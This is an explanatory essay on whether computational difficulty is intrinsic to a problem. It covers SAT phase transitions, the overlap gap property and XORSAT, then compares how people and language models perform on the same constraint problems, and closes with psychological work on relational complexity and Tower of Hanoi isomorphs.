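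2-SAT is easier to solve than 3-SAT because its clauses are shorter. In 2-SAT, "a or b" means that if a is false, b must be true, so one choice can start a chain of forced choices. A formula has no solution exactly when, for some variable, making it true forces it to be false and making it false forces it to be true. A solver can check for this by following the chains, without guessing. In 3-SAT, making a false in "a or b or c" still leaves a choice between b and c.

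The two classifications do not match because a sharp transition depends on nearly all of a problem's random instances, while NP-completeness may depend on only a few.

Physicists tried to save the connection by distinguishing gradual transitions from abrupt ones. In research that Marino describes, they looked at frozen variables, which have the same value in all the best solutions. At the transition, the proportion of frozen variables grows gradually from zero in 2-SAT but jumps in 3-SAT. They associated gradual transitions with polynomial running times and abrupt ones with exponential running times. This rule also has an exception, a problem called XORSAT.

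### Clusters of solutions

Formulas with longer clauses also count against the idea that the hard instances lie at the transition. With K terms per clause and K large, random formulas have solutions up to a density of about 2^K × ln 2. According to *The Overlap Gap Property* (Gamarnik, 2021), all known efficient algorithms stop finding them at about (2^K / K) × ln K. For K = 20, these densities are about 727,000 and 157,000. Between them, solutions almost certainly exist, but nobody knows an efficient way to find one.

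Some problems that seem hard have no such transition. Suppose a club has a million members and each pair has an even chance of knowing each other. The largest group of members who all know each other has about 40 people. A simple method builds a group by repeatedly adding anyone who knows everyone already in it. Each addition roughly halves the number of remaining candidates, so the method stops at about 20 people. In 1976 Richard Karp challenged others to find a better method, and Gamarnik reports that the problem was still open 45 years later.

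For long clauses, the density at which algorithms stop finding solutions is close to the density at which the solutions split into clusters. At lower densities, most solutions form one connected set, and changing a few variables at a time can turn any of them into any other without violating a clause. At higher densities, most solutions belong to separate clusters that differ in a fixed fraction of the variables. Any path of small changes between two clusters at some point violates a number of clauses proportional to the number of variables.

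Clusters alone do not prove that finding a solution is hard. A tiny fraction of solutions may lie outside the clusters, and an algorithm might find one of those. Gamarnik's example is the binary perceptron, the problem of choosing +1 or −1 for each of many weights so that certain random sums stay within limits. Nearly every solution is isolated in its own cluster, yet in experiments an algorithm has found solutions when there are few constraints.

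### The overlap gap property

The overlap gap property is a stricter condition that applies to every solution, including the rare ones outside the clusters. An instance has this property if there are two distances ν₁ < ν₂ such that any two solutions differ in either at most ν₁ variables or at least ν₂, so no two solutions are a medium distance apart. For problems that ask for the best solution, the condition applies to all solutions whose value is close enough to the best.

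Gamarnik shows how such a gap can make an algorithm fail. Suppose we replace the clauses of a random formula with 1,000 variables one at a time until none of the originals remain. Suppose also that the gap runs from 200 to 300 and holds even between solutions to different formulas in this sequence, and that every solution to the last formula differs from every solution to the first in at least 300 variables.

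Now consider an algorithm whose answer changes in fewer than 100 variables whenever a single clause changes. If it solved every formula in the sequence, its answers would start at distance 0 from the first answer and end at a distance of at least 300. None could lie between 200 and 300, so at some step the distance would have to jump from 200 or less to 300 or more, which requires changing at least 100 variables. The algorithm cannot do this, so it must fail on at least one formula.

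The argument rules out stable algorithms, meaning those whose answers change little when the input changes little. Researchers have to prove stability separately for each kind of algorithm and each problem. The largest class for which they have done so consists of algorithms that calculate each variable's value with a low-degree polynomial in the input data. For random K-SAT and several related problems, the degree can be as high as roughly N/log N. Many other methods are special cases of this class:

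- local algorithms, which set each variable by looking only at the constraints near it
- approximate message passing, in which variables and constraints repeatedly exchange estimates
- the Quantum Approximate Optimization Algorithm, a method designed for quantum computers.

For random K-SAT with long clauses, these results match the density at which known algorithms stop working. Proving this match required a version of the property that compares several solutions at once. Separate proofs show that two popular methods, Survey Propagation and WalkSAT, also fail when clauses are long. These proofs do not apply to 3-SAT, and Gamarnik thinks Survey Propagation may well succeed when clauses are short.

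The overlap gap property does not rule out all polynomial-time algorithms. For a few other problems, such as calculating the permanent of a matrix (a sum of products similar to the determinant), theorists have proved that a fast method for random instances would also give a fast method for every instance. Nobody has proved anything similar for random K-SAT or for the club. In 2021 Gamarnik knew of no problem that seemed hard on random instances but lacked the overlap gap property. That is evidence that the property is closely connected to hardness, although these problems seemed hard only because nobody had found a fast algorithm for them.

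### XORSAT

XORSAT replaces each clause with an equation that says whether the number of ones among certain variables is odd or even. Here is an instance with three equations, in which 1 + 1 counts as 0:

a + b + c = 1

a + b + d = 0

a + c + d = 1

Adding the first two equations cancels a and b and leaves c + d = 1. Adding this to the third equation leaves a = 0. With a = 0, the first two equations mean that b and c differ and that b and d are equal. The only solutions for (a, b, c, d) are therefore (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 1).

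This method is Gaussian elimination, the usual way to solve simultaneous equations. With about N equations in N variables, it takes about N³ steps, because it cancels each variable from up to N equations of up to N terms each.

Even this small example is harder for local search. The two solutions differ in three of the four variables, and changing any one variable in either solution violates every equation that contains it. Each variable appears in at least two equations. Large random instances are similar. With three variables per equation, the solutions split into clusters at 0.818 equations per variable and disappear at 0.918, according to *Relationship between clustering and algorithmic phase transitions in the random k-XORSAT model* (Altarelli, Monasson and Zamponi, 2007).

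*The Set of Solutions of Random XORSAT Formulae* (Ibrahimi, Kanoria and colleagues, 2015) proved that between these densities, the number of clusters grows exponentially with N. By Altarelli and colleagues' formula, the proportion of variables frozen within each cluster jumps from zero to about 70% at a density of 0.818. XORSAT therefore has an abrupt transition even though elimination solves it in polynomial time.

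In *Entropic barriers as a reason for hardness*, Bellitti, Ricci-Tersenghi and Scardicchio (2021) tested simulated annealing on instances with 100,000 variables and a guaranteed solution. Simulated annealing is a form of local search that accepts some changes that make things worse, but gradually accepts fewer of them. They tried four schedules, each ten times slower than the one before, but the number of violated equations seemed to level off at roughly 1,800. Every algorithm they analysed, classical or quantum, needed exponential time to reach a solution. Elimination would take at most about 10¹⁵ steps on an instance of this size, which is laborious but feasible.

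High barriers between clusters may not be the main obstacle. Bellitti and colleagues designed a search method that cannot cross large barriers, and it did as well as the best methods designed to cross them. They conclude that routes to a solution exist but are so rare that a local method seldom follows one.

*Limits of Sequential Local Algorithms on the Random k-XORSAT Problem* (Yung, 2024) proves that some local methods fail. These algorithms set variables in random order, looking only at nearby equations to choose each value. Above the clustering density, a simple version almost always fails if each equation has at least nine variables. With at least 13, the method fails even if it can calculate exactly how likely each value is, given the nearby equations. Yung expects the same for equations with as few as three variables, but has not proved it.

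### Why elimination succeeds

The overlap gap argument does not apply to elimination because elimination is not stable. If elimination always sets d to 0 when the equations leave d free, its answer in the example is 0, 0, 1, 0. Changing the first equation to a + b + c = 0 changes the answer to 1, 1, 0, 0, so a change to one digit of the input changes three of the four variables. In a large instance, changing one equation can affect variables far away from it, because elimination keeps combining equations.

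Bellitti and colleagues report that elimination also slows at the clustering density, where its running time goes from linear to cubic. Instances above that density are therefore harder for both kinds of solver than those below it, but the extra work is manageable for elimination and prohibitive for local search.

The two kinds of solver differ more in which problems are hard for them. Yung cites research suggesting that, among many random constraint problems, XORSAT is the hardest for random-walk methods such as WalkSAT. It is also extremely difficult for general-purpose satisfiability solvers that ignore the algebra. For a solver that can use elimination, XORSAT is easy and 3-SAT near its transition is harder. Adding an elimination routine to a general-purpose solver can therefore reverse which of the two problems is harder for it.

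Bellitti and colleagues note that elimination stops working if even a tiny fraction of the constraints are "or" clauses, because one cannot add such clauses together to cancel variables. The remaining equations may have far too many solutions to check against those clauses. For example, 850 independent equations in 1,000 variables have 2^150 solutions, or more than 10^45.

Altarelli and colleagues also describe a generalization of XORSAT whose solutions still form clusters but can be harder to find. Each variable can take d values, and in each constraint, the values of all but one variable determine the remaining one. XORSAT is the case d = 2. The clustering and satisfiability densities are the same for every d, but with three variables per constraint, the problem is NP-complete when d is 4 or more. We therefore can't tell from the arrangement of solutions alone whether a fast algorithm exists.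 We also can't tell from NP-completeness whether random instances are hard, because it concerns the worst case.

Someone who thinks difficulty is intrinsic can reply that XORSAT was always easy and that local search was a poor way to measure its difficulty. On this view, a problem's difficulty is the work the best algorithm needs, and the equations that make elimination possible are as much a part of the instance as its density. The reply is consistent, but it implies that the easy-hard-easy curve and the overlap gap property describe difficulty for a broad family of solvers rather than intrinsic difficulty. That family includes most general-purpose search methods but not every efficient algorithm. Many researchers suspect that random 3-SAT is hard for all solvers, but nobody has ruled out an efficient algorithm for it comparable to elimination for XORSAT.

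## The same constraint problems given to people and language models

Programmers designed both backtracking and local search, but not the way people or language models solve constraint problems. People and language models therefore allow a more direct test of intrinsic difficulty. If a property such as clause density makes an instance hard in itself, changing that property should affect very different solvers in the same way.

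### Knapsacks, routes and light bulbs

In the knapsack problem, each item has a weight and a value, and the solver must decide whether some selection reaches a target value without exceeding a weight limit. Suppose four items have weights 2, 5, 8 and 4 and values 3, 2, 6 and 9. The first and last items reach a target value of 12 within a weight limit of 12, but no selection reaches a value of 15 within a limit of 10.

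*Phase transition in the knapsack problem* (Yadav, Sardina and colleagues, 2018) expresses the weight limit as a share of the items' total weight and the target value as a share of their total value. Random instances change abruptly from solvable to unsolvable roughly where the two shares are equal. Two solvers using different methods both took longest in this region.

Yadav and colleagues then looked at data from 22 people who had each worked on 15 instances with ten items. The task was to find the most valuable selection, not to answer a yes-or-no question. The researchers treated each pause between moves as time spent deciding whether a better selection existed, and the average pause was longest near the phase transition. This is indirect evidence, since people also pause to read the weights and values.

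In a later experiment at the University of Melbourne, people answered the yes-or-no versions directly. Twenty-four people worked on 3-SAT, shown as rows of light bulbs. Each bulb stood for a clause and lit up when at least one of its three switches was in the right position. Another 23 people judged whether a route through 20 cities could stay within a given length. The researchers compared both groups' results with earlier ones for the knapsack problem.

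Half of the instances were near the phase transition, which is at a density of about 4.8 for random formulas with five variables. The other half were far above or below it. The last column of the table compares the odds of a correct answer, which are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong.

| Problem | Size | Time limit | Mean accuracy | Odds near the transition, relative to far from it |
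|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-SAT | 5 variables | 110 seconds | 87% | About one fifth |
| Route planning | 20 cities | 40 seconds | 85% | About one eighth |
| Knapsack | 6 items | 25 seconds | 83% | About one quarter |

A person who gets 95% of 3-SAT formulas right far from the transition would get about 79% right near it. People also spent longer on problems near the transition, about 16 seconds for 3-SAT formulas and about five seconds for routes. Computer scientists had identified this kind of property by studying algorithms, but it also predicted people's accuracy in a logical task, a visual task and an arithmetic task. This is some of the best evidence for the intrinsic view.

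The researchers also measured how far each instance was from the borderline between yes and no. If the shortest possible route is 95 km long, a limit of 96 km or 94 km makes a harder question than a limit of 120 km. This distance explained 74% of the variation in average accuracy across route instances and 47% across knapsack instances, but only 17% across 3-SAT instances. For 3-SAT, the distance is the number of clauses that even the best choice of values leaves unsatisfied, relative to the number of variables. It is zero for every formula with a solution, so it cannot rank those formulas. Calculating the distance also requires first solving the instance or a harder version of it.

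People spent longer on 3-SAT formulas at a density of 7 than near the transition, so their times did not follow the easy-hard-easy curve. They were about as accurate at a density of 7 as at a density of 2, however. A formula with five variables has 35 clauses at a density of 7 and ten at a density of 2, and people took longer when there were more clauses to read.

The instances were also very small. Five variables have only 32 combinations of values, and the researchers chose the sizes and time limits so that people would get about 85% of the answers right.

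### Small formulas and DeepSeek R1

In *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?*, Hazra, Venturato and colleagues (2025) gave five language models random 3-SAT formulas with up to ten variables, drawn from a pool of about 5,000. They presented some as lists of numbers and others as menu puzzles, in which the model had to choose dishes so that every guest got something they liked or avoided something they disliked. In the main version, the model had to give a solution or say that none existed.

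Four of the models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3) did well at low and high densities, but their accuracy fell to about 10% near the transition. DeepSeek R1, which its developers trained to write long chains of thought, also did worse there, but it was still more accurate on the hard formulas than the other models were on the easy ones.

Four of the five models and the people in Melbourne did better when more of the possible combinations satisfied the formula, but R1's accuracy did not depend on this number. R1 also used methods that satisfiability solvers use, such as working out forced values and backtracking after a contradiction. But it made mistakes that a program would not make, such as checking only 47 of 48 clauses, and it sometimes gave up before it had tried every option.

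R1's effort resembled people's in one respect. It wrote more tokens as the density rose and still wrote many beyond the transition. Hazra and colleagues explain that R1 tried several approaches before answering that a formula had no solution.

In a separate test, GPT-4 Turbo only had to translate the menu puzzle into a formula, which a conventional solver then solved. This combination was right almost 100% of the time at every density, so formulas of this size had no hard region for it.

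### Larger formulas and the habit of answering yes

*Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* (Zhang, Chen and Chen, 2026) tested 12 models on formulas with 75 variables, using 320 formulas at each of five densities from 3.5 to 5.5. A conventional solver did the most work near the transition, but the models did not show the easy-hard-easy pattern.

Most models labeled nearly every formula satisfiable. They were therefore almost always right at a density of 3.5, where nearly all formulas have a solution, and almost always wrong at 5 and above, where hardly any do. GPT-5 came closest to the correct pattern. It labeled fewer formulas satisfiable as the density rose, but the decline was too gradual and began at too high a density.

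*The Tell-Tale Trace* (2026) reports the same tendency in Llama3-70B, which was right on 53% of satisfiable formulas and 16% of unsatisfiable ones. People in the Melbourne experiment did worse on satisfiable 3-SAT formulas, perhaps because they answered "no" when they had not found a solution in time. Satisfiable formulas were therefore harder for people but easier for these models.

That reversal is weak evidence about difficulty, because a solver that always answers "yes" gets every satisfiable formula right. Zhang and colleagues dealt with this by testing models on pairs of formulas. They started with an unsatisfiable formula and made one small edit that gave it a solution, such as negating a variable in one clause or deleting a clause.

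For example, there are eight different clauses that contain all three of the variables a, b and c, and each rules out one of the eight combinations of values. A formula with all eight clauses has no solution. Deleting "a or b or c" leaves exactly one solution, in which all three variables are false.

A model gets credit for a pair only if it classifies both formulas correctly. Zhang and colleagues call the proportion of pairs a model gets right the accurate differentiation rate. A model that always answers "satisfiable" has 50% accuracy on the individual formulas but scores zero on the pairs. Tossing a coin for each formula would score 25% on the pairs on average.

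Scores were close to 100% for the smallest formulas and fell as the number of variables grew. By 25 variables, models without long chains of thought typically scored below 20%. GPT-5 scored 79% at 25 variables and 35% at 50, where only about a fifth of its runs finished before the time limit. On 2-SAT, it remained highly consistent up to 50 variables. 2-SAT is therefore easier than 3-SAT for both the models and conventional algorithms.

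### Why the two studies differ

Hazra and colleagues found a dip near the transition and Zhang and colleagues did not, but their tests differed in several ways, including the number of variables. Ten variables have 1,024 combinations, while 75 have about 4 × 10²². A formula with 75 variables also has more than 330 clauses at a density of 4.5. A model that sometimes misses one clause in 48 would have trouble checking that many, even with a sound method. At this size, most models may have been guessing at every density, which would hide any difference between easy and hard instances.

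Hazra and colleagues' main test also gave no credit for answering "yes" without a correct solution, while Zhang and colleagues scored the yes-or-no answer, so a guess could earn credit. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026) recommends checking solutions for this reason, and reports that Llama-3.3-70B called 88.3% of the unsatisfiable formulas it was given satisfiable.

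The studies also measured effort differently. Hazra and colleagues counted the tokens that R1 wrote. Zhang and colleagues asked each model to report how many decision points and contradictions it had met, and these numbers did not peak near the transition. But a model can report numbers that don't match what it did, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that the reports did not reflect the kind of search a solver does. The lack of a peak is therefore poor evidence that the hard formulas required no extra effort.

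Newer models have replaced those in both studies, so the scores no longer measure what current language models can do. They can still show that two solvers respond differently to the same change in a problem instance.

### One problem in three forms

A reduction changes the form of an instance but not its answer. Zhang and colleagues used reductions to translate their paired formulas into vertex cover and three-dimensional packing problems. In vertex cover, the solver decides whether a limited number of points in a network can include at least one end of every line. In the packing problem, the solver decides whether objects can fit together under certain placement rules.

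Zhang and colleagues report that most models gave the same answer to the formula and its translation in over 80% of cases. Across all models, agreement was 75.3% for vertex cover and 80.2% for packing. This suggests that a model's decisions are fairly stable when the form of the problem changes, but a model that always answered "yes" would also show perfect agreement.

The effect was larger for the pairs. At 25 variables, GPT-5's score fell from 79% on formulas to about 27% on vertex cover. Models' answers to the formula were correct in 73% of the cases where they differed from the answers to the vertex cover version, and in 53% of the cases where they differed from the answers to the packing version.

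The translation also makes an instance longer. In the textbook reduction to vertex cover, a formula with 25 variables and 100 clauses becomes a network with 350 points and 625 lines. Complexity theorists ignore this growth because it is polynomial, but it may make the problem much harder for a model that makes more errors on longer inputs. So even though the two problems are provably equally hard up to polynomial overhead, their difficulty can differ greatly for a particular solver.

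### Formulas with similar densities

In random formulas, the density and the work a solver must do change together near the transition, so a model's failure there may be due to either one. *Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard* (Verma, 2026) separated the two by using formulas with nearly the same density that take a solver very different amounts of work.

These formulas describe a puzzle on a network. Each line gets a 0 or a 1, and the total at each point must be odd or even, as specified. Every line has two ends, so the totals at all the points always add up to an even number. If the puzzle requires an odd number of odd totals, it has no solution. Gaussian elimination shows this quickly, because adding all the equations gives 0 = 1. Solvers that rely on resolution have no such shortcut and need far more steps when the network is densely interconnected than when it is shaped like a ladder.

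The table shows how often three models correctly labeled a formula as having no solution. The second column gives the median number of contradictions the Glucose solver reached on formulas with about 24 variables. The last row covers much denser random formulas.

| Formulas with no solution | Contradictions met by Glucose | Llama 3.3 | Llama 4 | Mistral Large 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Densely interconnected network | 113 | 18% | 53% | 30% |
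| Ladder | 33 | 38% | 22% | 47% |
| Random, density 6 | 11 | 27% | 0% | 2% |

Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large 3 did better on ladders, as Glucose did, but Llama 4 did much worse on them. The random formulas were the easiest for Glucose and among the hardest for all three models. The order of difficulty therefore differed between Glucose and the models, and also from one model to another.

The comparison does not rule out agreement on larger differences. Verma reports that the gap between the two kinds of network reaches a factor of 51 for Glucose, but only at about 60 variables. The models worked on formulas with 12 to 30 variables, where the gap was mostly a factor of about 3.5. Most of their scores were also below the 50% expected from random guessing, so a preference for one answer may explain much of the pattern. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*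 (2026) also identifies these network formulas as a core weakness of language models. It required written proofs and included newer models such as GPT-5.2.

Verma then renamed the variables and shuffled the clauses in the pigeonhole formulas from Haken's theorem, which left the formulas logically the same and their shortest resolution proofs the same length. Llama 3.3 correctly called all five original formulas unsatisfiable, but it was right on only 7% of the rewritten versions. Llama 4 was almost always wrong on both the original and rewritten formulas.

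Llama 3.3 may have partly recognised a familiar pattern. It wrongly answered "unsatisfiable" for 19% of satisfiable formulas that resembled the pigeonhole ones, compared with 2% of random formulas of the same size and density. Five original formulas are too few to show how common such effects are. But a measure of difficulty based only on a formula's logical structure would give the original and rewritten versions the same value, so it could not predict Llama 3.3's results.

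## Laboratory studies of what people find hard

Since the 1970s, psychologists have given people sets of puzzles that look different but share the same logic, like Verma's rewritten formulas. They have also tried to use a problem's structure to predict how hard people will find it. If difficulty is a property of the task, these predictions should hold however the problem is worded and whoever attempts it.

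### Relational complexity

Halford, Wilson and Phillips (1998), in *Processing capacity defined by relational complexity*, argue that people find a problem hard when they have to relate many variables at once in one step of reasoning. They call the number of these variables relational complexity.

For example, if people choose a restaurant based only on how much money they have, the choice relates two variables, the money and the restaurant. If they also spend more on important occasions, especially when they have plenty of money, the choice relates three. Hunger might add a fourth by making people extravagant unless they are really poor. Because the effect of each factor depends on the others, a person has to consider them together.

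| Relation | Variables | Example | Age at which children typically manage it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unary | 1 | Fido is a dog | 1 |
| Binary | 2 | A cat is bigger than a mouse | 2 |
| Ternary | 3 | 3 + 2 = 5 | 5 |
| Quaternary | 4 | 4/8 = 12/24 | About 11 |

Halford and colleagues rate a task's relational complexity by its most complex step when a person uses the least demanding strategy "available to humans". Counting the peas in a box takes many steps, but each one is easy, so the task has low relational complexity. Like von Kriegstein's definition, this one includes a reference solver.

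The measure can differ sharply from computational complexity. Some problems in vision are NP-complete, yet people see without noticeable effort. Ordinary arithmetic takes little computation but a lot of concentration. Halford and colleagues suggest that vision relies on specialised machinery with a high capacity, while reasoning requires representing relations explicitly.

Halford and colleagues put the limit for adults at about four variables, or one quaternary relation. This agrees with research on memory, where *The Magical Mystery Four* estimates that young adults can keep three to five meaningful items in a central store. They also tried to explain the limit with neural network models. In one model, a network that represents each item by 16 numbers needs 16⁴ = 65,536 units to connect the parts of a ternary relation and 16⁵ = 1,048,576 for a quaternary one. The number of units needed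 rises steeply with the number of variables, although the model can lose many units before it starts to fail. If this explanation is right, the limit comes from how humans represent relations, and a solver built differently might not share it.

### Two problems step by step

A transitive inference combines two comparisons to reach a third. For example, if Tom is smarter than John, and John is smarter than Stan, then Tom is smarter than Stan.

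1. The first statement relates Tom and John, which is a binary relation. It means that John comes second or third.
2. The second statement relates John and Stan, another binary relation. By itself, it means that John comes first or second.
3. Together, the statements put John second, with Tom first and Stan third. This step relates three people, so it is ternary.
4. The answer compares Tom with Stan and is binary again.

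The problem's relational complexity is therefore three. In 1986 Murray Maybery, John Bain and Halford tested whether the third step is the hardest. Adults solved such problems on a screen and said "beep" whenever they heard a tone. A slow response suggests that reasoning is taking up most of a person's capacity. People responded more slowly while working on the second statement, when they had to combine it with the first. The slowdown did not occur with statements about four different people, such as "Tom is smarter than John" and "Peter is smarter than Stan", which cannot be combined.

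Class inclusion is the understanding that a class contains its subclasses. Suppose a bowl holds five apples and three bananas, and a child is asked whether there are more apples or more pieces of fruit. To answer, the child has to see that the apples and the other fruit together make up the fruit. This relates three classes, so the problem also has a relational complexity of three. Comparing the apples with the bananas takes only a binary relation, but it doesn't answer the question. Adding pears to the bowl would not change the complexity, because the child can treat the bananas and pears as one class of other fruit.

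Children under five have trouble with both problems but succeed at versions that need only one binary relation at a time. The two problems may not be equally demanding, however. Daniel Berch and Elizabeth Foley point out in a commentary published with the 1998 article that the number of pieces of fruit changes whenever the number of apples does, and that keeping track of this may take extra capacity. Foley's experiments gave some support to this idea but did not settle the question.

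### When three variables are really two

Counting the variables in a problem can overstate its complexity, because some relations break down into simpler ones without losing information. Halford and colleagues give this example:

- John played tennis at the school.
- John played soccer at the park.
- Mark played soccer at the park.

These facts involve a person, a game and a place, but the relation is really binary because we can split it into two lists. One pairs people with the games they played, and the other pairs tennis with the school and soccer with the park. Joining the lists by game gives back exactly the three original facts.

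Now suppose Mark also played soccer at the school. The second list then places soccer at both the park and the school, so joining the lists also produces "John played soccer at the school", which is not among the facts. Splitting the facts by person or by place produces false combinations too. The relation is therefore ternary, and the added sentence has raised the relational complexity from two to three.

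Like the intrinsic measures based on description length, the test uses only the facts, not people's results. But it measures the complexity of the relation, and a person may find a way to do the task without representing the whole relation.

### Evidence for the measure

In an experiment with coloured blocks, Glenda Andrews and Halford gave young children rules such as "red above green" and "green above blue". Some children built a tower that followed the rules, while others had to say in advance whether red or blue would be higher. Building was easier. This could have been because the children could handle the blocks, or because they could follow one rule at a time, whereas predicting required them to combine two. When Andrews and Halford varied the number of rules needed for each decision separately from the type of task, the number of rules explained most of the differences in performance,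 and the type of task had no significant further effect.

Andrews and Halford also asked adults to rate sentences like these:

- The emu that the kangaroo passed slept.
- The clown that the teacher that the actor liked watched laughed.

To understand the second sentence, the reader has to fill five roles: who liked, who was liked, who watched, who was watched and who laughed. The reader cannot fill them one at a time because the verbs come at the end. Participants judged only sentences with four or five roles incomprehensible, and those with five received 88% of these judgements. Of those judgements, 96% concerned sentences with one clause inside another. "The actor liked the teacher that watched the clown that laughed" has the same content and the same five roles, but it lets the reader deal with one verb at a time. The number of roles therefore causes trouble mainly when the wording forces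 readers to consider the roles together.

Researchers can also use statistical interactions to stop people from dividing a problem into parts. In a two-way interaction, the effect of one factor depends on another, as when a fertiliser helps one crop and harms a second. In a three-way interaction, that pattern depends on a third factor, such as rainfall. Halford and colleagues asked 30 academics and graduate students to name the most complex interaction they could interpret with confidence. Ten said two-way, fourteen said three-way and six said four-way.

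Self-reports are weak evidence, so *How many variables can humans process?* (Halford, Baker and colleagues, 2005) tested the limit directly by asking people to interpret graphs of interactions between variables. The participants were academics accustomed to such data, according to the blog post *You can handle four variables at a time* (2005). Their accuracy and speed fell significantly between three-way and four-way interactions, and they did no better than chance on a five-way interaction. The University of Queensland (2005) reported that their confidence also fell.

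Whether this confirms a limit of exactly four depends on what counts as a variable. The 1998 article counts the outcome as well as the factors, so a three-way interaction has four variables and a four-way interaction has five. By that count, participants' accuracy fell at five variables and reached chance at six. If we count only the factors, it fell at four and reached chance at five. Either way, performance fell over a narrow range.

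In another commentary on the 1998 article, James Waltz, Barbara Knowlton and Keith Holyoak describe striking evidence from patients with brain damage. It comes from a task in which people arranged name cards by height. In the easy version, the statements followed the order of the names, for example "Bob is taller than Fred" and then "Fred is taller than Sam". A person could add one name at a time, which takes only binary relations. In the hard version, the statements came in a scrambled order, so the person had to combine two of them.

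Patients with damage to the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, got over 80% right on the easy version, even with five names, but performed at chance on the hard one. Patients with damage to the temporal lobes and healthy people scored above 80% on both. Both versions had the same number of names and the same number of statements, so the amount of information cannot explain the difference.

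But the frontal patients did better than the temporal patients on several memory tests. So combining two statements was harder than remembering for the frontal patients, and the reverse was true for the temporal patients. Relational complexity can predict the order of difficulty within a family of reasoning tasks, but the order across different families differs between people.

### Chunking and segmentation

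If people can relate only about four variables at once, they need ways to handle more complicated ideas. One of the two methods Halford and colleagues describe is chunking, which combines several variables into one. For example, velocity is distance divided by time, so understanding it means relating three variables, but a driver who reads 60 km/h from a dial treats it as a single quantity. The driver can then use velocity to think about acceleration, and treat acceleration as a single quantity to think about force. The drawback is that a chunk hides its parts, so the driver has to unpack velocity again to work out how it changes when the distance doubles.

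Segmentation divides a task into steps that a person does one after another, as in adding long numbers column by column. People use both methods to solve the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, which has three pegs and a stack of discs with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disc at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one.

With two discs, the player plans to move the large disc to peg C and therefore first moves the small one to peg B. This plan relates four things, two discs and two destinations. With three discs, the full plan relates six things, which is more than most people can manage. An experienced player treats the top two discs as a single small pyramid and plans to move the pyramid out of the way and the largest disc to C. This plan relates only four things, as does the separate problem of moving the pyramid. Practice has reduced the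 complexity of the hardest step from six to four, although the rules of the puzzle have not changed.

### Does the measure depend on the strategy?

Critics objected that chunking and segmentation make complexity hard to measure. John Sweller argued that researchers can't grade a problem until they know which variables a particular person has already chunked. A beginner may have to think about what distance, time and speed mean before relating them, while an expert recognises the type of problem and recalls the solution. Juan Pascual-Leone called chunking and segmentation "theoretical loopholes" for explaining why people can solve problems that should be too complex for them under the theory.

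A dispute about stacking cups illustrates the critics' concern. Usha Goswami showed children two sets of three cups. The experimenter pointed to the smallest, middle or largest cup in one set, and the child had to find the matching cup in the other. Four-year-olds were right 86% of the time and three-year-olds 70%, although the task seems to need a ternary relation, which, according to the theory, children first manage at about five.

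Halford and colleagues replied that many children could have succeeded without processing a ternary relation. If the sizes in one set were 1, 5 and 9 and those in the other were 2, 6 and 10, a child could match cup 5 with cup 6 because they were the closest in size. They calculated that a child who always did this would be right 78% of the time. The three-year-olds' results therefore show nothing about ternary relations, and the four-year-olds' results show little. The calculation is convincing, but they made it after they knew the results. If researchers could always find an easier strategy after a surprising success, no success could count against the theory.

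In their reply to the critics, *Relational Complexity Metric Is Effective When Assessments Are Based on Actual Cognitive Processes*, Halford, Wilson and Phillips accept that the grade depends on the process a person uses. They argue that the grade is still not arbitrary, because two rules limit the choice of process. The first is that a person can use a chunk only after learning it, so experimenters can prevent chunking by using unfamiliar material. The second is that nobody can deal with variables one at a time when the meaning of each depends on the others.

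One example is the question whether 4/8 equals 12/24. A person who relates all four numbers at once has to handle a quaternary relation. A person who works out that each side is 0.5 takes two ternary steps and then compares the results. The second method is easier to carry out, but a person who has to invent it must first understand how all four numbers fit together, so applying a policy can be easier than finding one.

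Halford and colleagues also made some predictions before collecting data. Comparing two weights or two distances on a balance scale requires only a binary relation, so they predicted that two- and three-year-olds could do either. Other theories said children gain this ability at about three and a half to five years. Halford and Dalton confirmed the prediction in 1995. A later experiment confirmed another prediction, that children begin to consider weight and distance together at about five. These results are a better response to the charge of loopholes than general rules are.

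The reply successfully defends the theory, but it does not support the view that difficulty is intrinsic to the task. The same written problem can have different relational complexities for two people, or for one person before and after practice. The measure comes closest to describing the problem alone when everyone tested is new to it and cannot break it into parts.

### Raven's matrices

In 1990 Patricia Carpenter, Marcel Just and Peter Shell reached a similar conclusion about working memory without counting related variables. They studied Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test in which each item is a grid of figures with one missing. The test-taker has to find the rules behind the grid and choose the figure that completes it. One rule might add a line to the figure at each step along a row, while another changes its shading.

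People made more errors on items with more rules. To explain why, Carpenter and colleagues wrote two computer programs, one that performed like a typical college student and one that performed like the best students. The better program could find more abstract rules. It could also keep track of more goals, so it could set aside a rule it had found while it looked for the next. Both programs received the same items, so the difference in their results came from how they were built.

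The number of goals and the number of related variables may measure the same load. Halford and colleagues show that in the Tower of Hanoi, plans with two, three and four goals relate four, six and eight things respectively. They consider relational complexity more general because it also applies to problems solved in one step, which have no subgoals. Waltz, Knowlton and Holyoak found that their frontal patients failed on matrix problems that required combining two relations, as they had with the scrambled names.

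### One puzzle with different stories

Two problems are isomorphs if each position and move in one corresponds to exactly one in the other, so a solution to either can be translated into a solution to the other. In 1985 Kenneth Kotovsky, John Hayes and Herbert Simon compared how long people took to solve several isomorphs of the Tower of Hanoi.

Some of their versions were about monsters holding crystal globes. In the "move" version, the monsters pass globes to one another, so the globes correspond to the discs and the monsters to the pegs. In the "change" version, each monster keeps its globe but can shrink or expand it, so the monsters correspond to the discs and the three possible globe sizes to the pegs.

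The change version took people about twice as long as the move version. The hardest isomorph took up to 16 times as long as the easiest, which was the original puzzle with discs and pegs. No measure based only on positions and moves can predict such a gap, since these are the same in every isomorph.

Kotovsky and colleagues attributed the gap to how much each version loads working memory. In the original puzzle, the player can see where every disc is and can lift only the top disc on a peg. In the change version, nothing physical stops the player from making an illegal move. The player has to remember the rules, imagine the globe at its new size and compare it with the others. Learning the rules well enough to apply them without effort frees memory for planning.

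Sweller puts more weight on knowledge from outside the laboratory. On this account, people find an isomorph easy when it resembles something familiar, and most people have experience with stacking objects but not with changing the size of a monster's globe. The two explanations are compatible, because familiar rules take less effort to remember.

The gap between easy and hard versions also depends on the experimental conditions. It was substantially smaller when people solved such puzzles at a computer workstation rather than with pencil and paper. The ratio of 16 to 1 is therefore the largest reported for one set of conditions and does not hold under all conditions.

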